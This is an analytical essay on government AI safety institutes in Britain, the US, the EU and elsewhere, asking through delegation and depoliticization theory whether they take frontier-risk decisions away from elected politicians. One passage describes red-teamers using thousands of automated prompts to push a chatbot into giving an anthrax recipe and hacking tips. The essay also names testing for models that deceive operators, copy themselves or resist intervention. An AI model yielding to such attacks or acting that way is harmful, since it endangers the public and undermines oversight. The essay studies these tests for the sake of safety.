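# Government AI safety institutes and the depoliticization of decisions about frontier AI risk

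## The institutes and the powers they have

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Britain opened the first in November 2023. The United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore and Australia followed, and the European Union has an AI Office that tests models and also enforces a law. Somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable, whether that is the testers, a minister, a legislature or the company that built the model. Political scientists call it depoliticization when politicians no longer answer for such a choice, or no longer seem to. This is an obvious criticism to make of the institutes, because their experts are unelected. How far it holds depends first on how much power the institutes have, and most have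 very little.

### How a test runs

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the group changes with almost every major release. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that the term is contested and kept narrower systems in scope if they could do great harm.

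An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. A pre-release evaluation takes place before the public can use the model, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. The department's paper set out four areas for testing: abilities that criminals or other attackers could misuse; effects on society, such as manipulation and bias; weaknesses in the safeguards; and loss of control, which covers a model that deceives its operators, copies itself or resists intervention.

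A test begins when the developer grants access, which in Britain and the United States happens under a voluntary agreement. Developers frequently give the US centre versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). This helps because testers learn little about what a model knows about anthrax if it refuses to discuss the subject. The UK institute's researchers, however, receive no information about how companies train their top models, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026.

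The testers then combine several methods, since no single one gives a full view of a model's risks. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's review of the UK institute's work up to November 2024, describes three. Automated benchmarks test a model on hundreds of questions to measure its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, a specialist in the threat works through a scenario with the model in depth. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or computer science undergraduates attempt potentially harmful tasks with the model's help, and researchers measure whether it gives them an advantage.

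The New York Times report describes four members of a red team in London testing a chatbot that at first declined to list the ingredients for anthrax. The team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually listed the materials and equipment and gave a step-by-step recipe. The institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

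The findings then go to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back, according to Xander Davies, who leads the red team. The institute also works with British national security agencies. It publishes some of its research but shares much of the rest only with certain government agencies and companies, because the results often contain sensitive material. The developer decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead as planned. According to Ilott and Leung, the government gains an empirical basis for deciding whether and how to intervene. The test itself does not give the government the legal means to do so.

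In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced its model Mythos but kept it from general release, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to test the model. Security experts widely cited the institute's findings, which it published six days after the announcement, but the decision to withhold Mythos was Anthropic's own.

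### The UK institute

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. The founding paper, which the technology secretary presented to Parliament, gave the institute three tasks: to evaluate advanced models, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The paper also states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not declare any system safe or bear responsibility for a decision to release one. The paper's definition of an evaluation also excludes a pass or a fail.

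Those limits have lasted longer than the institute's leaders expected. In 2024 Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, wrote of government plans to give it a legal basis in an act of Parliament, which they thought it needed for power and independence. In October 2026 its access to unreleased models still depended on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute was then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Anthropic was not giving anyone outside the United States access to one of Anthropic's newest models. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies classifies the institute as an advisory body in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), which seems right.

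Britain's institute is well funded compared with others of its kind. It has £360 million in public funding and roughly 100 employees, recruited from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Salaries below the senior leadership go up to £145,000 a year, and many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, The Straits Times). The funding gives the institute the capacity to evaluate models, 16 of them in its first year, but no right to see any particular model.

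The institute changed departments in July 2026, when the government split up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. On 30 November 2026, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, posted their open *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on a web page whose footer still placed the institute in the old department.

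In both departments, the institute has been a unit of the ministry, and the government appears to fill its senior posts directly. The Cabinet Office, the prime minister and the AI minister jointly announced Leung's appointment as vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

### The US centre

The US centre dates back to a 2023 executive order under President Biden. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that ordinarily works on measurement and technical standards.

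Anthropic and OpenAI made the first testing agreements in 2024. Both agreements continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let the centre test models before and after release, in classified settings if needed, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. By that date it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition. The centre's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

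On 2 June 2026, a month after the May agreements, President Trump signed an executive order creating a second voluntary scheme. It asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners; an earlier draft had reportedly said 90 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

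The centre does not lead this scheme. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* names the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as its designers. They need only consult the commerce secretary, who acts here through the director of NIST. A classified benchmark determines which models qualify for the review, and Tom's Hardware reports that the NSA sets the threshold. An intelligence agency therefore decides which models qualify, using a threshold the public cannot see. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the centre does have a part in the framework.

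Washington can still stop a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and disclosed on 12 June that it had received an export control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for all customers worldwide. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* called the directive the first use of export controls on an AI model itself, rather than on hardware such as chips.

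Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly informed Anthropic of the order, according to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*. The government was said to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic had looked at the demonstration and thought the problem minor. They disagreed about how much danger was acceptable, and the government, which had the legal power, prevailed until the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The power to impose such controls belongs to the department and its secretary, and the centre, a few levels down in the same department, has no comparable power.

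### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and works under the AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and heavier duties if their models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Commission holds the enforcement powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, and exercises them through the Office.

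The Office can first request documents and information from a developer, including the results of the developer's own safety tests. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, using outside experts if needed, and require access to it, including the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply at any of these steps, including by refusing access for an evaluation, can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

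Under the Act, a developer may put a model on the European market without the Office's prior approval, whereas a drug company needs a medicines regulator's approval before it can sell a new drug.

### Who can do what

Other governments have set up smaller bodies, mostly modelled on the UK's. In 2024, Japan and Canada opened theirs and Singapore gave the task to a university research centre. Australia's is the newest of the four. In May 2026 it agreed, under a memorandum, to share research findings and information on frontier models with the UK institute, and possibly to exchange staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the memorandum in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

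| Body | Legal form | Legal powers over developers | Who appoints the head | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Unit of a ministry, the Cabinet Office since July 2026 | None; access by voluntary agreement | Apparently the government | The developer; the institute takes no release decisions |
| US centre | Unit of NIST, in the Commerce Department | None; access by voluntary agreement | The Commerce Department | The developer; the Commerce Department can cut off foreign access through export controls |
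| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Can request information, evaluate models, have them restricted or withdrawn, and seek fines | The Commission | The developer, or the Commission acting through the Office |
| Japan | Unit inside a public agency for information technology | None | Presumably the host agency | The developer; the institute cannot |
| Canada | Office in the federal innovation department | None | Presumably the department | The developer; the institute cannot |
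| Singapore | Research centre at Nanyang Technological University | None | Presumably the university | The developer; the institute cannot |
| Australia | Part of the federal industry department | None | Presumably the department | The developer; the institute cannot |

Six of these seven bodies can only advise. A developer can refuse a request for access from the institutes in London, Washington or Tokyo, or release a model against their advice, and they cannot penalize it. If it defies the AI Office in either way, it risks a fine and eventually an order to withdraw the model from the European market.

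## Why governments delegate to unelected bodies

Political scientists developed the theory of delegation to explain why politicians would give away a power they hold. They studied bodies such as central banks, constitutional courts and the agencies that regulate electricity or telephones, which have far more power than most AI safety institutes. They did not have bodies that test AI models in mind, and some of their explanations fit the institutes poorly.

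### Principals and agents

*Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) uses the technical name for these bodies, non-majoritarian institutions, to mean governmental bodies that have some specialised public authority of their own and are neither directly elected by voters nor directly managed by elected politicians. Such a body may have formal links to a ministry, but one that is only a department or office of a larger bureaucracy does not count. The paper therefore leaves out most executive agencies, which carry out policy under a minister's direction.

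Read strictly, this definition covers hardly any of the institutes. The UK institute and the US centre are both units inside government departments, and neither has authority over developers. The European Commission does qualify, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate body. Thatcher and Stone Sweet also define delegation narrowly, as a decision in public law that transfers policy-making authority away from representative bodies. Parliament has passed no act transferring authority to the UK institute, which was given its task by ministers. In the looser sense of assigning a task, governments have delegated to all of the institutes.

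Political scientists took their usual model of delegation from economics. The principal is whoever delegates, typically a legislature or a cabinet, and the agent is the body that receives the power. Agents develop their own interests, including a sincere interest in what they think is the best policy, so what they do may differ from what the principal wanted. Economists call this difference agency loss. A principal can limit it in advance by granting narrow powers, or later by monitoring the agent and reversing its decisions. But an agent that can do nothing without permission saves its principal very little work, so a principal that delegates has to accept some loss.

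Thatcher and Stone Sweet define an agent's zone of discretion as the powers the principal has granted minus the controls it has kept. Neither can be measured, so the subtraction is conceptual. Constitutional courts and independent central banks have the largest zones, because they hold great powers and politicians often need a constitutional amendment to reverse their decisions. Regulators have less discretion, and executive agencies have the least. An ordinary law, a court ruling or sometimes a minister's order can undo a regulator's decisions, and regulators depend on a yearly budget.

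The UK institute would be near the bottom of this scale, but it need not stay there. Thatcher and Stone Sweet report that British governments expected their competition authorities to be largely symbolic, a way to reassure business, but that these authorities came to exert considerable power. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also became much more independent of politicians than its legal position implied.

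### Four reasons to give power away

The oldest explanation is that politicians lack the expertise to write detailed policy on a technical subject, or to keep adapting it as conditions change, so they set up an agency of specialists. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that this does not fully explain delegation. Elected politicians write very detailed tax law, and ministries and parliamentary committees can hire experts while keeping the decision for themselves.

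Delegation also saves time and effort. As a bill becomes more specific, its costs and benefits become clearer, and legislators find it harder to agree. They can avoid much of this disagreement by passing a general law, leaving the details to an agency and moving on to other business.

Politicians may also delegate so that somebody else has to answer for an unpopular decision. Majone cites the American political scientist Morris Fiorina, who wrote that legislators who delegate broadly "avoid or at best disguise their responsibility" for the consequences. But Fiorina also argued that they cannot be sure what the agency will do, so cautious legislators should prefer to delegate narrowly.

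Majone accepted that the arguments from cost and blame had some merit, but noted that neither explains why European governments seldom delegated to independent bodies in the past and now do so often. He thought the main reason today was the need for credible commitment. A commitment is credible if others believe its maker will keep it even when tempted to break it. Elected politicians are bad at making such commitments because they have little incentive to adopt a policy that will pay off only after the next election, and because one parliament cannot bind the next.

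His clearest case is a public utility. Suppose a government wants a company to build a water network and promises to let it charge fair prices. Once the pipes are in the ground, the company cannot move them, and politicians can please every household by forcing prices below cost. A company that expects this will build too little or nothing at all. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians argue that they did so to stop cities from imposing rules so onerous that companies would stop investing.

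A president who controlled the US Federal Reserve could be similarly tempted to overstimulate the economy before every election. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, lists the Fed's protections: its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and its income comes from government securities and does not depend on Congress. Caputo proposed that AI companies give their internal safety teams comparable protection from the chief executive.

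Thatcher and Stone Sweet argue that politicians who delegate to make their commitments credible defeat the purpose if they keep many controls over the agent, while those who only want expert help can keep as many as they like. The evidence for this is mixed. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation that bore on the Commission's powers and found that constraints were generally associated more with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency, roughly the reverse of what the argument predicts.

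A further problem with explaining institutions by their usefulness is that governments had trouble making credible promises long before the 1980s but seldom responded by creating independent bodies. Thatcher and Stone Sweet think copying explains much of the later spread. European countries borrowed competition authorities from one another, and professional networks of economists and lawyers, who gained influence from the new bodies, helped make them the accepted form of good government. The smaller AI institutes also look like copies, since most of them followed the British model within about a year of its appearance. A government that copies another country's institute may have no worked-out reason for wanting one.

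### A commitment problem in numbers

In an invented example, releasing an AI model brings society benefits worth 10. The release also does harm worth 8 without safeguards, or 1 with them. Release is worth 5 to the developer, and the safeguards cost it 3. If the model is not released, nobody gains or loses anything.

A minister announces that she will refuse a licence to any unsafe model, but she decides only when the model is finished. The developer skips the safeguards because it expects her to grant the licence anyway. Once the model is finished, refusing would leave society with 0 and granting the licence would leave it with 10 − 8 = 2, so she grants it. The developer ends up with 5 instead of the 2 it would have had after paying for safeguards.

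Now suppose that parliament gives the decision to a body that must by law refuse any model without safeguards. The developer gets 0 if it skips them and 2 if it buys them, so it buys them. Society gets 10 minus 1, or 9. Counting the developer's 3 as a cost to society still leaves 6, three times what the minister achieved.

| Who decides | If the developer skips safeguards | If the developer buys safeguards | What the developer does |
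|---|---|---|---|
| Minister, once the model is finished | Licence granted: society 2, developer 5 | Licence granted: society 9, developer 2 | Skips |
| Body bound to refuse unsafe models | Licence refused: society 0, developer 0 | Licence granted: society 9, developer 2 | Buys |

The minister in this example, who is neither corrupt nor careless, picks the better of her two options, and the developer takes advantage of the fact that she will.

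The body helps only if she cannot easily overrule it. If she can reverse a refusal with a telephone call, she will do so to gain the 2, and the developer will go back to skipping safeguards. She has to lose more than 2 by overruling it, whether in votes, embarrassment or parliamentary time. Majone argued more generally that an agency adds no credibility if politicians lose almost nothing by interfering with its decisions, but that it may lose legitimacy if they can hardly interfere at all. He thought German merger control handled this well. The economics minister could overrule the Federal Cartel Office, but only publicly and after obtaining a second independent body's opinion, and ministers seldom tried.

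However, the whole argument depends on the 10 and the 8, which are political judgements. Testers may be able to estimate how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task. To turn that estimate into an 8, somebody has to decide how a small chance of many deaths compares with faster medical research or cheaper software, and whether harm to people who never use the model counts as much as benefits to its customers.

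Small disagreements about these numbers change the conclusion. A minister who puts the harm at 11 would refuse the unsafe model anyway, because 10 minus 11 is a loss, so there would be no commitment problem to solve. If the harm is only 3, safeguards that cost 3 prevent harm worth 2, and the strict body makes society worse off by 1. Parliament has to judge these numbers before it can write the body's statute, and running the tests does not entitle experts to make that judgment for it.

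### Trustees, and which questions suit them

Majone describes a body that politicians cannot easily overrule as a trustee rather than an ordinary agent, like someone who manages property for another person's benefit. An agent does what the principal wants and can be corrected, while a trustee governs in the principal's place, usually with broad powers, and can often make decisions that bind the principal too. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, Majone argued that this fiduciary principle should be the central element in how such institutions work.

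The same body can be both a trustee and an agent. The European Commission acts as a trustee when it enforces the competition rules in the EU's founding treaty, and more as an agent when it applies ordinary EU legislation, which the member states' governments and the European Parliament can amend. The AI Act is ordinary legislation, so on this view the AI Office is part of an agent, even though it can threaten a company with a very large fine. Central banks differ in the same way. A majority in the German parliament could always have changed the law that made the Bundesbank independent, whereas changing the status of the European Central Bank requires the consent of every member state, with minor exceptions. Thatcher and Stone Sweet concede that nobody has established exactly where an agent turns into a trustee.

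Majone wrote that elected politicians can transfer their powers to a trustee but not their legitimacy. He argued that whether people should accept a trustee's rule depends on the kind of question it decides. In his view, experts can settle questions of efficiency, where a good answer makes some people better off and nobody worse off. A majority might even do worse on these questions by sacrificing its own long-term interests for something it wants now. But elected politicians should decide redistributive questions, where some people gain and others lose whatever the answer.

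Majone knew that an agency with a narrow task would sometimes face redistributive questions. An environmental rule can cost jobs, and a merger decision can upset a government's industrial policy. He argued that elected politicians should be able to override the agency in such cases, but openly and by a publicly known procedure. Otherwise, the agency should have to give reasons for its decisions so that courts, other experts and the public can check them. He did not think Europe had achieved this. In his account, British utility regulators formally answered to Parliament but faced little structured supervision and were willing to withhold crucial facts from the public.

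Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, accept Majone's principle but doubt that many policies satisfy it. They place policies on a continuum rather than in his two classes. Product standards and food safety are close to the efficient end, because once the law is in place there are few correct answers and little left to distribute. Interest rates and competition policy come next. Much European single market regulation is further along, since cheaper imports help consumers but ruin some local producers, and public spending is at the far end. They conclude that Majone gives good reasons to insulate a food safety agency but none to insulate decisions that create winners and losers.

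This seems right to me of frontier models as well, or at least of the decision to release one.

Engineers are the right people to judge whether a filter blocks a particular attack. When a company releases a model that sometimes helps criminals, its customers and shareholders benefit, while the victims may be people who never used the model.

Follesdal and Hix make another objection that would hold even if experts always chose what voters wanted. Voters form their preferences partly by listening to parties argue. If nobody contests a policy in public, voters' silence does not prove that they agree with it, and they have no reliable way to change course if the experts' judgement gets worse. Insulated bodies are also not necessarily safe from private interests, because the industries that independent regulators oversee lobby them heavily and may capture them.

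Europe has already had a dispute of this kind over a new technology, genetically modified crops. Skogstad (2008) describes a regulatory process in which the two ideas of delegation conflicted. The process was supposed to earn its legitimacy by following the agent model, but the trustee model prevailed. Scientists still disagreed about the environmental risks at the time.

### The Bank of England's division of labour

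Central banks offer a way to divide a decision that is partly technical and partly political. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994), Debelle and Fischer distinguished two kinds of independence. A bank with goal independence chooses what to aim for, and could decide that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence chooses only how to reach its goal. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government set its goals.

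The Bank of England got a similar arrangement three years later, in 1997, when the new Labour government made it independent of the Treasury. The government did this almost overnight and had not promised it in its manifesto. The government sets the inflation target, and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate meant to achieve it. Voters who think the target is too strict can therefore blame the government, and the committee has to answer for it if inflation misses the target.

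Debelle and Fischer wanted politicians to keep control of the central bank's goal because fighting inflation reduces output and employment, and they did not think a bank isolated from political pressure should decide how much of this loss a country ought to bear. They measured the loss as the output a country gave up, as a percentage of GDP, for each percentage point by which inflation fell. In the disinflation of the early 1980s, the figure was 1.83 for the United States and 3.56 for Germany, whose central bank was famous for its independence. *The Unending Search for Monetary Salvation* adds that a bank without goal independence is easier to hold to account because others have stated what it is supposed to achieve.

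The division is imperfect because, when prices jump, a central bank still has to decide how fast to bring inflation down, and a faster return to the target usually means a deeper recession. The economic case for independence is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Debelle and Fischer found that among industrialised countries, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, but the relationship disappeared when researchers included developing countries. The relationship among industrialised countries may also partly reflect a tendency for countries that dislike inflation to set up independent banks.

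To copy this arrangement for frontier AI, elected politicians would have to say how much risk is acceptable, in terms testers could measure. That is much harder than setting an inflation target, because statisticians already publish inflation figures every month. The UK institute has something like instrument independence, since its staff choose the tests, but its founding paper sets no pass mark. It resembles a central bank that publishes inflation statistics but has no inflation target and cannot set interest rates.

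### The four motives and the institutes

Of the reasons for delegating, the need for expertise best explains the institutes. Few civil servants could get a chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax and then explain to the developer how they did it. The institutes' design also fits this reason, since a government that wants only expert help can keep the experts under close control, and governments have done so by putting them inside ministries. But as Majone said, politicians can hire experts without giving up the decision. If expertise is the reason, the UK institute looks more like a well-paid group of in-house advisers than a body with delegated power.

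In a discussion that the European Commission recorded, Majone warned about risk analysis in which scientists make discretionary choices that officials are not competent to judge. If something goes wrong, it is unclear who is responsible. A minister who reads that a model gives novices little help with a weapon faces much the same problem, because that finding depends on which novices the testers recruited, what tasks they set and how much time they allowed.

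The theory that legislators delegate to save time and effort explains less. It applies when they leave the details of a law to an agency. Britain has no such law, and was able to start testing quickly because it needed none. The theory fits the EU better, because legislators there wrote general duties for developers into the AI Act and left the Commission to work out, model by model, whether a company has complied.

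Commitment is a poor explanation for delegating to the institutes. The body in the invented example changed the developer's behaviour because it could refuse a licence and had to do so. Most of the institutes cannot refuse anything, and a developer that ignores them still gets its 5. Under the voluntary agreements, the developer promises access and the government has to hope that it keeps its promise. The statutory basis that Ilott and Leung wanted for the UK institute would not have changed this unless it had included a power to block or penalise.

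The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and lifted them within weeks. The government may have had good reasons for both decisions. But commitment requires that developers know in advance what will happen, and they can't know this when a department can use and withdraw a power as it sees fit.

The EU AI Office is the partial exception, because the Commission can penalise a developer after a release. In the example, a fine would make the developer buy safeguards if the expected penalty exceeded their cost of 3. If the Commission catches only half of the offenders, the fine must exceed 6. The developer must also believe that the Commission will impose the fine, which is less certain. Majone (2000) argued that the Commission was developing a commitment problem of its own as it became more political and more dependent on the European Parliament, and he recommended giving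 more powers to independent European agencies. The EU did not follow that advice when it put the AI Office inside the Commission.

Independence might not have solved the problem either. *The crisis of long-termism* describes how the Commission and the European Central Bank justified their authority by claiming to see further ahead than elected governments, and argues that this claim looks increasingly outdated when the EU governs from one emergency to the next. *Reversing Delegation* (Stone Sweet et al., 2022) observes that elected officials have also become more willing to challenge independent bodies and sometimes try to take back their powers. A developer deciding whether to pay for safeguards would have to consider whether the strict regulator will still be in place when the model is ready.

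Governments cannot easily shift blame to a body that makes no decisions. The UK institute's founding paper says the institute is not responsible for any model release, and when the US government restricted Fable 5, the commerce secretary, a politician, reportedly informed the company. National governments can more easily blame the European Commission, because they can say it made the decision. In Britain, a minister asked about a dangerous model could still truthfully say that experts had tested it, without saying who had decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

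## What depoliticization means, and the case that the institutes do it

Scholars of depoliticization study how ministers avoid answering for their choices by pointing to experts, and the arrangements that let them do so. Most of these scholars think depoliticization moves the politics of a decision to where voters find it harder to see, rather than removing it as the word suggests.

### Governing at one remove

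The British political scientist Peter Burnham gave the standard definition of depoliticization in 2001, in an article about how Tony Blair's government managed the economy. He described it as governing by "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, explains that this appeals to governments because they can pursue unpopular policies and escape some of the consequences if the decisions come from a body that voters notice less and cannot vote out.

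Politicians may give up less control than they seem to. British governments wrote the rules that limit their own borrowing, and have often broken or adjusted them. The rules still matter in budget policy, partly because ministers find it useful to appeal to fiscal discipline. Wamsley also points out that handing a decision to experts is itself a political act, and that somebody could in principle be held accountable for it.

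Five years after Burnham's article, Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller described three tactics that politicians use for this purpose. In one, the institutional tactic, politicians set broad aims and leave the detailed decisions to an arm's-length body. The EU did this in the AI Act. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as transparency and human oversight, and leaves the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn them into technical specifications. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects that these bodies are translating values into engineering without the legislators' democratic authority.

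The rule-based tactic is to adopt an explicit rule and then say that it leaves no room for choice. The classified benchmark in President Trump's voluntary review scheme could be used this way. If a model went unreviewed and later caused harm, an official could say that it had fallen below the threshold, as though nobody had chosen the threshold. Because the benchmark is classified, voters cannot read it and complain that it is too loose, as they can with a borrowing rule.

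With the preference-shaping tactic, politicians persuade people that a matter lies outside politics. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives the Department of Government Efficiency as an American example. According to the paper, the department's promise that AI could run large parts of the federal government helped to discredit career civil servants and made a transfer of power look like a technical change.

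### Where the issue goes

In 2007 Colin Hay, another British political scientist, distinguished four places an issue can be. It can be in government, where officials decide it, or in public debate outside government. It can also be in the private sphere, where families and companies deal with it themselves, or in what he called the realm of necessity, where people believe nobody can do anything about it. Politicization moves an issue towards government, and depoliticization moves it away.

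Wood and Flinders (2014) complained in *Rethinking depoliticisation* that research in this field had concentrated on governments. They used Hay's scheme to separate three forms, which Wood (2014) summarises in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*. In governmental depoliticization, the familiar kind, ministers hand decisions to technocrats. Societal depoliticization happens when journalists, campaigners and politicians stop discussing an issue, whoever formally controls it. In discursive depoliticization, people may discuss an issue constantly but treat the outcome as inevitable, or consider only one policy. A furious public argument about AI would be depoliticized in this sense if everybody assumed that no country could slow the technology's development.

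An issue can also be politicized and depoliticized at the same time. Wood mentions fertility treatment, which governments may regulate at arm's length while the public argues about it.

Hay's scheme makes it harder to accuse the institutes of depoliticization. Until 2023 AI companies decided for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, so the question was in the private sphere. When the British government set up its institute, it moved part of the question into government, which Hay would call politicization. To call it depoliticization, a critic has to compare the institutes with something more political that would probably have existed without them, such as a law that Parliament had debated.

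### Following the science

Delegation and depoliticization often occur together, but during the Covid-19 pandemic British ministers depoliticized decisions without delegating them. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, states that SAGE does not formulate policy and confines its advice to scientific matters. Ministers kept the legal power to close schools and order people to stay at home, but they repeatedly told the public that they were following the science.

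This could not have been literally true. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure will prevent, but not how many it must prevent to justify the lost teaching. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, called the phrase a misleading mantra and said that ministers had looked to scientists for judgements that only politicians can make.

*Just following the science* (Fafard and Cassola, 2023) describes a study of how political leaders in Australia, Canada and the UK used such claims in national newspapers. Leaders cited scientific advice to give their policies authority, and later to fend off criticism. In some cases, both politicians and their opponents presented chief medical officers as having made contentious decisions. Newspaper reports can show how politicians used these claims, but not how many readers believed them.

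The Covid-19 Inquiry thought the phrase did mislead people. In a passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), it found that ministers had given the false impression of acting solely on SAGE's advice and had been much less open about the economic and social advice they received. It added that this impression may have contributed to threats and abuse against some of the experts. Flinders, in *Matthew Flinders asks whether politicians or experts will carry the can*, had worried that politicians were drawing scientists into a blame game by passing them awkward questions at press conferences. He thought the pandemic had politicised science as never before, and if he was right, depoliticizing the decisions had made the scientists a political target.

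Trueblood (2020), in *Following the Science*, asked whether ministers had unlawfully delegated their decisions to scientists. In British law a public authority may not give away a decision that a statute assigns to it alone. The Coronavirus Act 2020 required the minister only to "have regard to" the chief medical officer's advice before closing schools, so the decision remained with the minister. When campaigners challenged school closures in court, the judges treated the scientists' contribution as advice and did not consider whether it amounted to delegation. Trueblood was less sure where advice ended and delegation began, particularly at the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a newer body that was to make specific recommendations and whose minutes the public could not read.

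Paul Cairney's *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* finds that early policy was highly consistent with SAGE's advice, which suggests that SAGE had more power than its legal position implies. If ministers do whatever their advisers recommend, the advisers are in effect deciding. But advice and policy may also have matched because advisers limited themselves to options they expected ministers to accept.

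Responsibility eventually came back to the politicians. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) blames the acts and omissions of the UK's four governments for making lockdown inevitable. It cites modelling in which locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The report came out in November 2025, three years after Boris Johnson, the prime minister for most of the pandemic, left office.

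| | Still argued over as a political choice | Presented as a matter for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians delegated the decision | Fertility treatment, where governments regulate it at arm's length | Interest rates under an independent central bank |
| Politicians kept the decision | The US Commerce Department's restriction of Fable 5 | Covid measures that ministers attributed to "the science" |

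SAGE is the closest of these cases to an advisory body such as the UK institute. But SAGE advised ministers on decisions they were about to make, while the institute advises developers on theirs. A minister who says that experts have tested a model may therefore be protecting the company as well as herself. Trueblood's legal question hardly arises, because no British statute gives ministers the power to decide whether models are released, so they have no such decision to hand over unlawfully.

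### The charge as an argument

Applied to the institutes, the theory gives the following argument.

1. Decisions about frontier risk turn on contested values.
2. The institutes' work settles those decisions in practice.
3. The institutes work in insulation from elected control.
4. Insulation and technical presentation reduce public contest and make politicians less answerable.

Therefore, the institutes depoliticize frontier risk.

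One could test the claim about values by looking for people who accept the same test results, agree about what those results predict, and still disagree about whether a company should release the model. They must agree about the predictions because two officials who tolerate the same amount of harm may disagree only about how many criminals would use the model, which is a dispute about facts. If most disputes ended once everyone had the same data and forecasts, the claim would be false. The quarrel over Fable 5 fits the claim only loosely, because the government and Anthropic may have differed over how easily others could get around the safeguards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* supports the claim by arguing from safety engineering that a safety framework can work only within a level of risk that society has accepted.

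The second premise depends on the words "in practice", since six of the seven institutes described earlier have no legal power over a release. The most useful evidence would come from cases where an institute found a serious weakness and the developer wanted to go ahead. If developers usually delayed or changed the model, and no minister or legislature considered the matter again, the institute would in effect have settled it. If developers usually released the model anyway, or had made up their minds before the test, the premise would fail. Outsiders can check few such cases because the institutes keep many results confidential. Even the Mythos case is ambiguous, because the UK institute's published findings don't show that the institute influenced Anthropic's decision.

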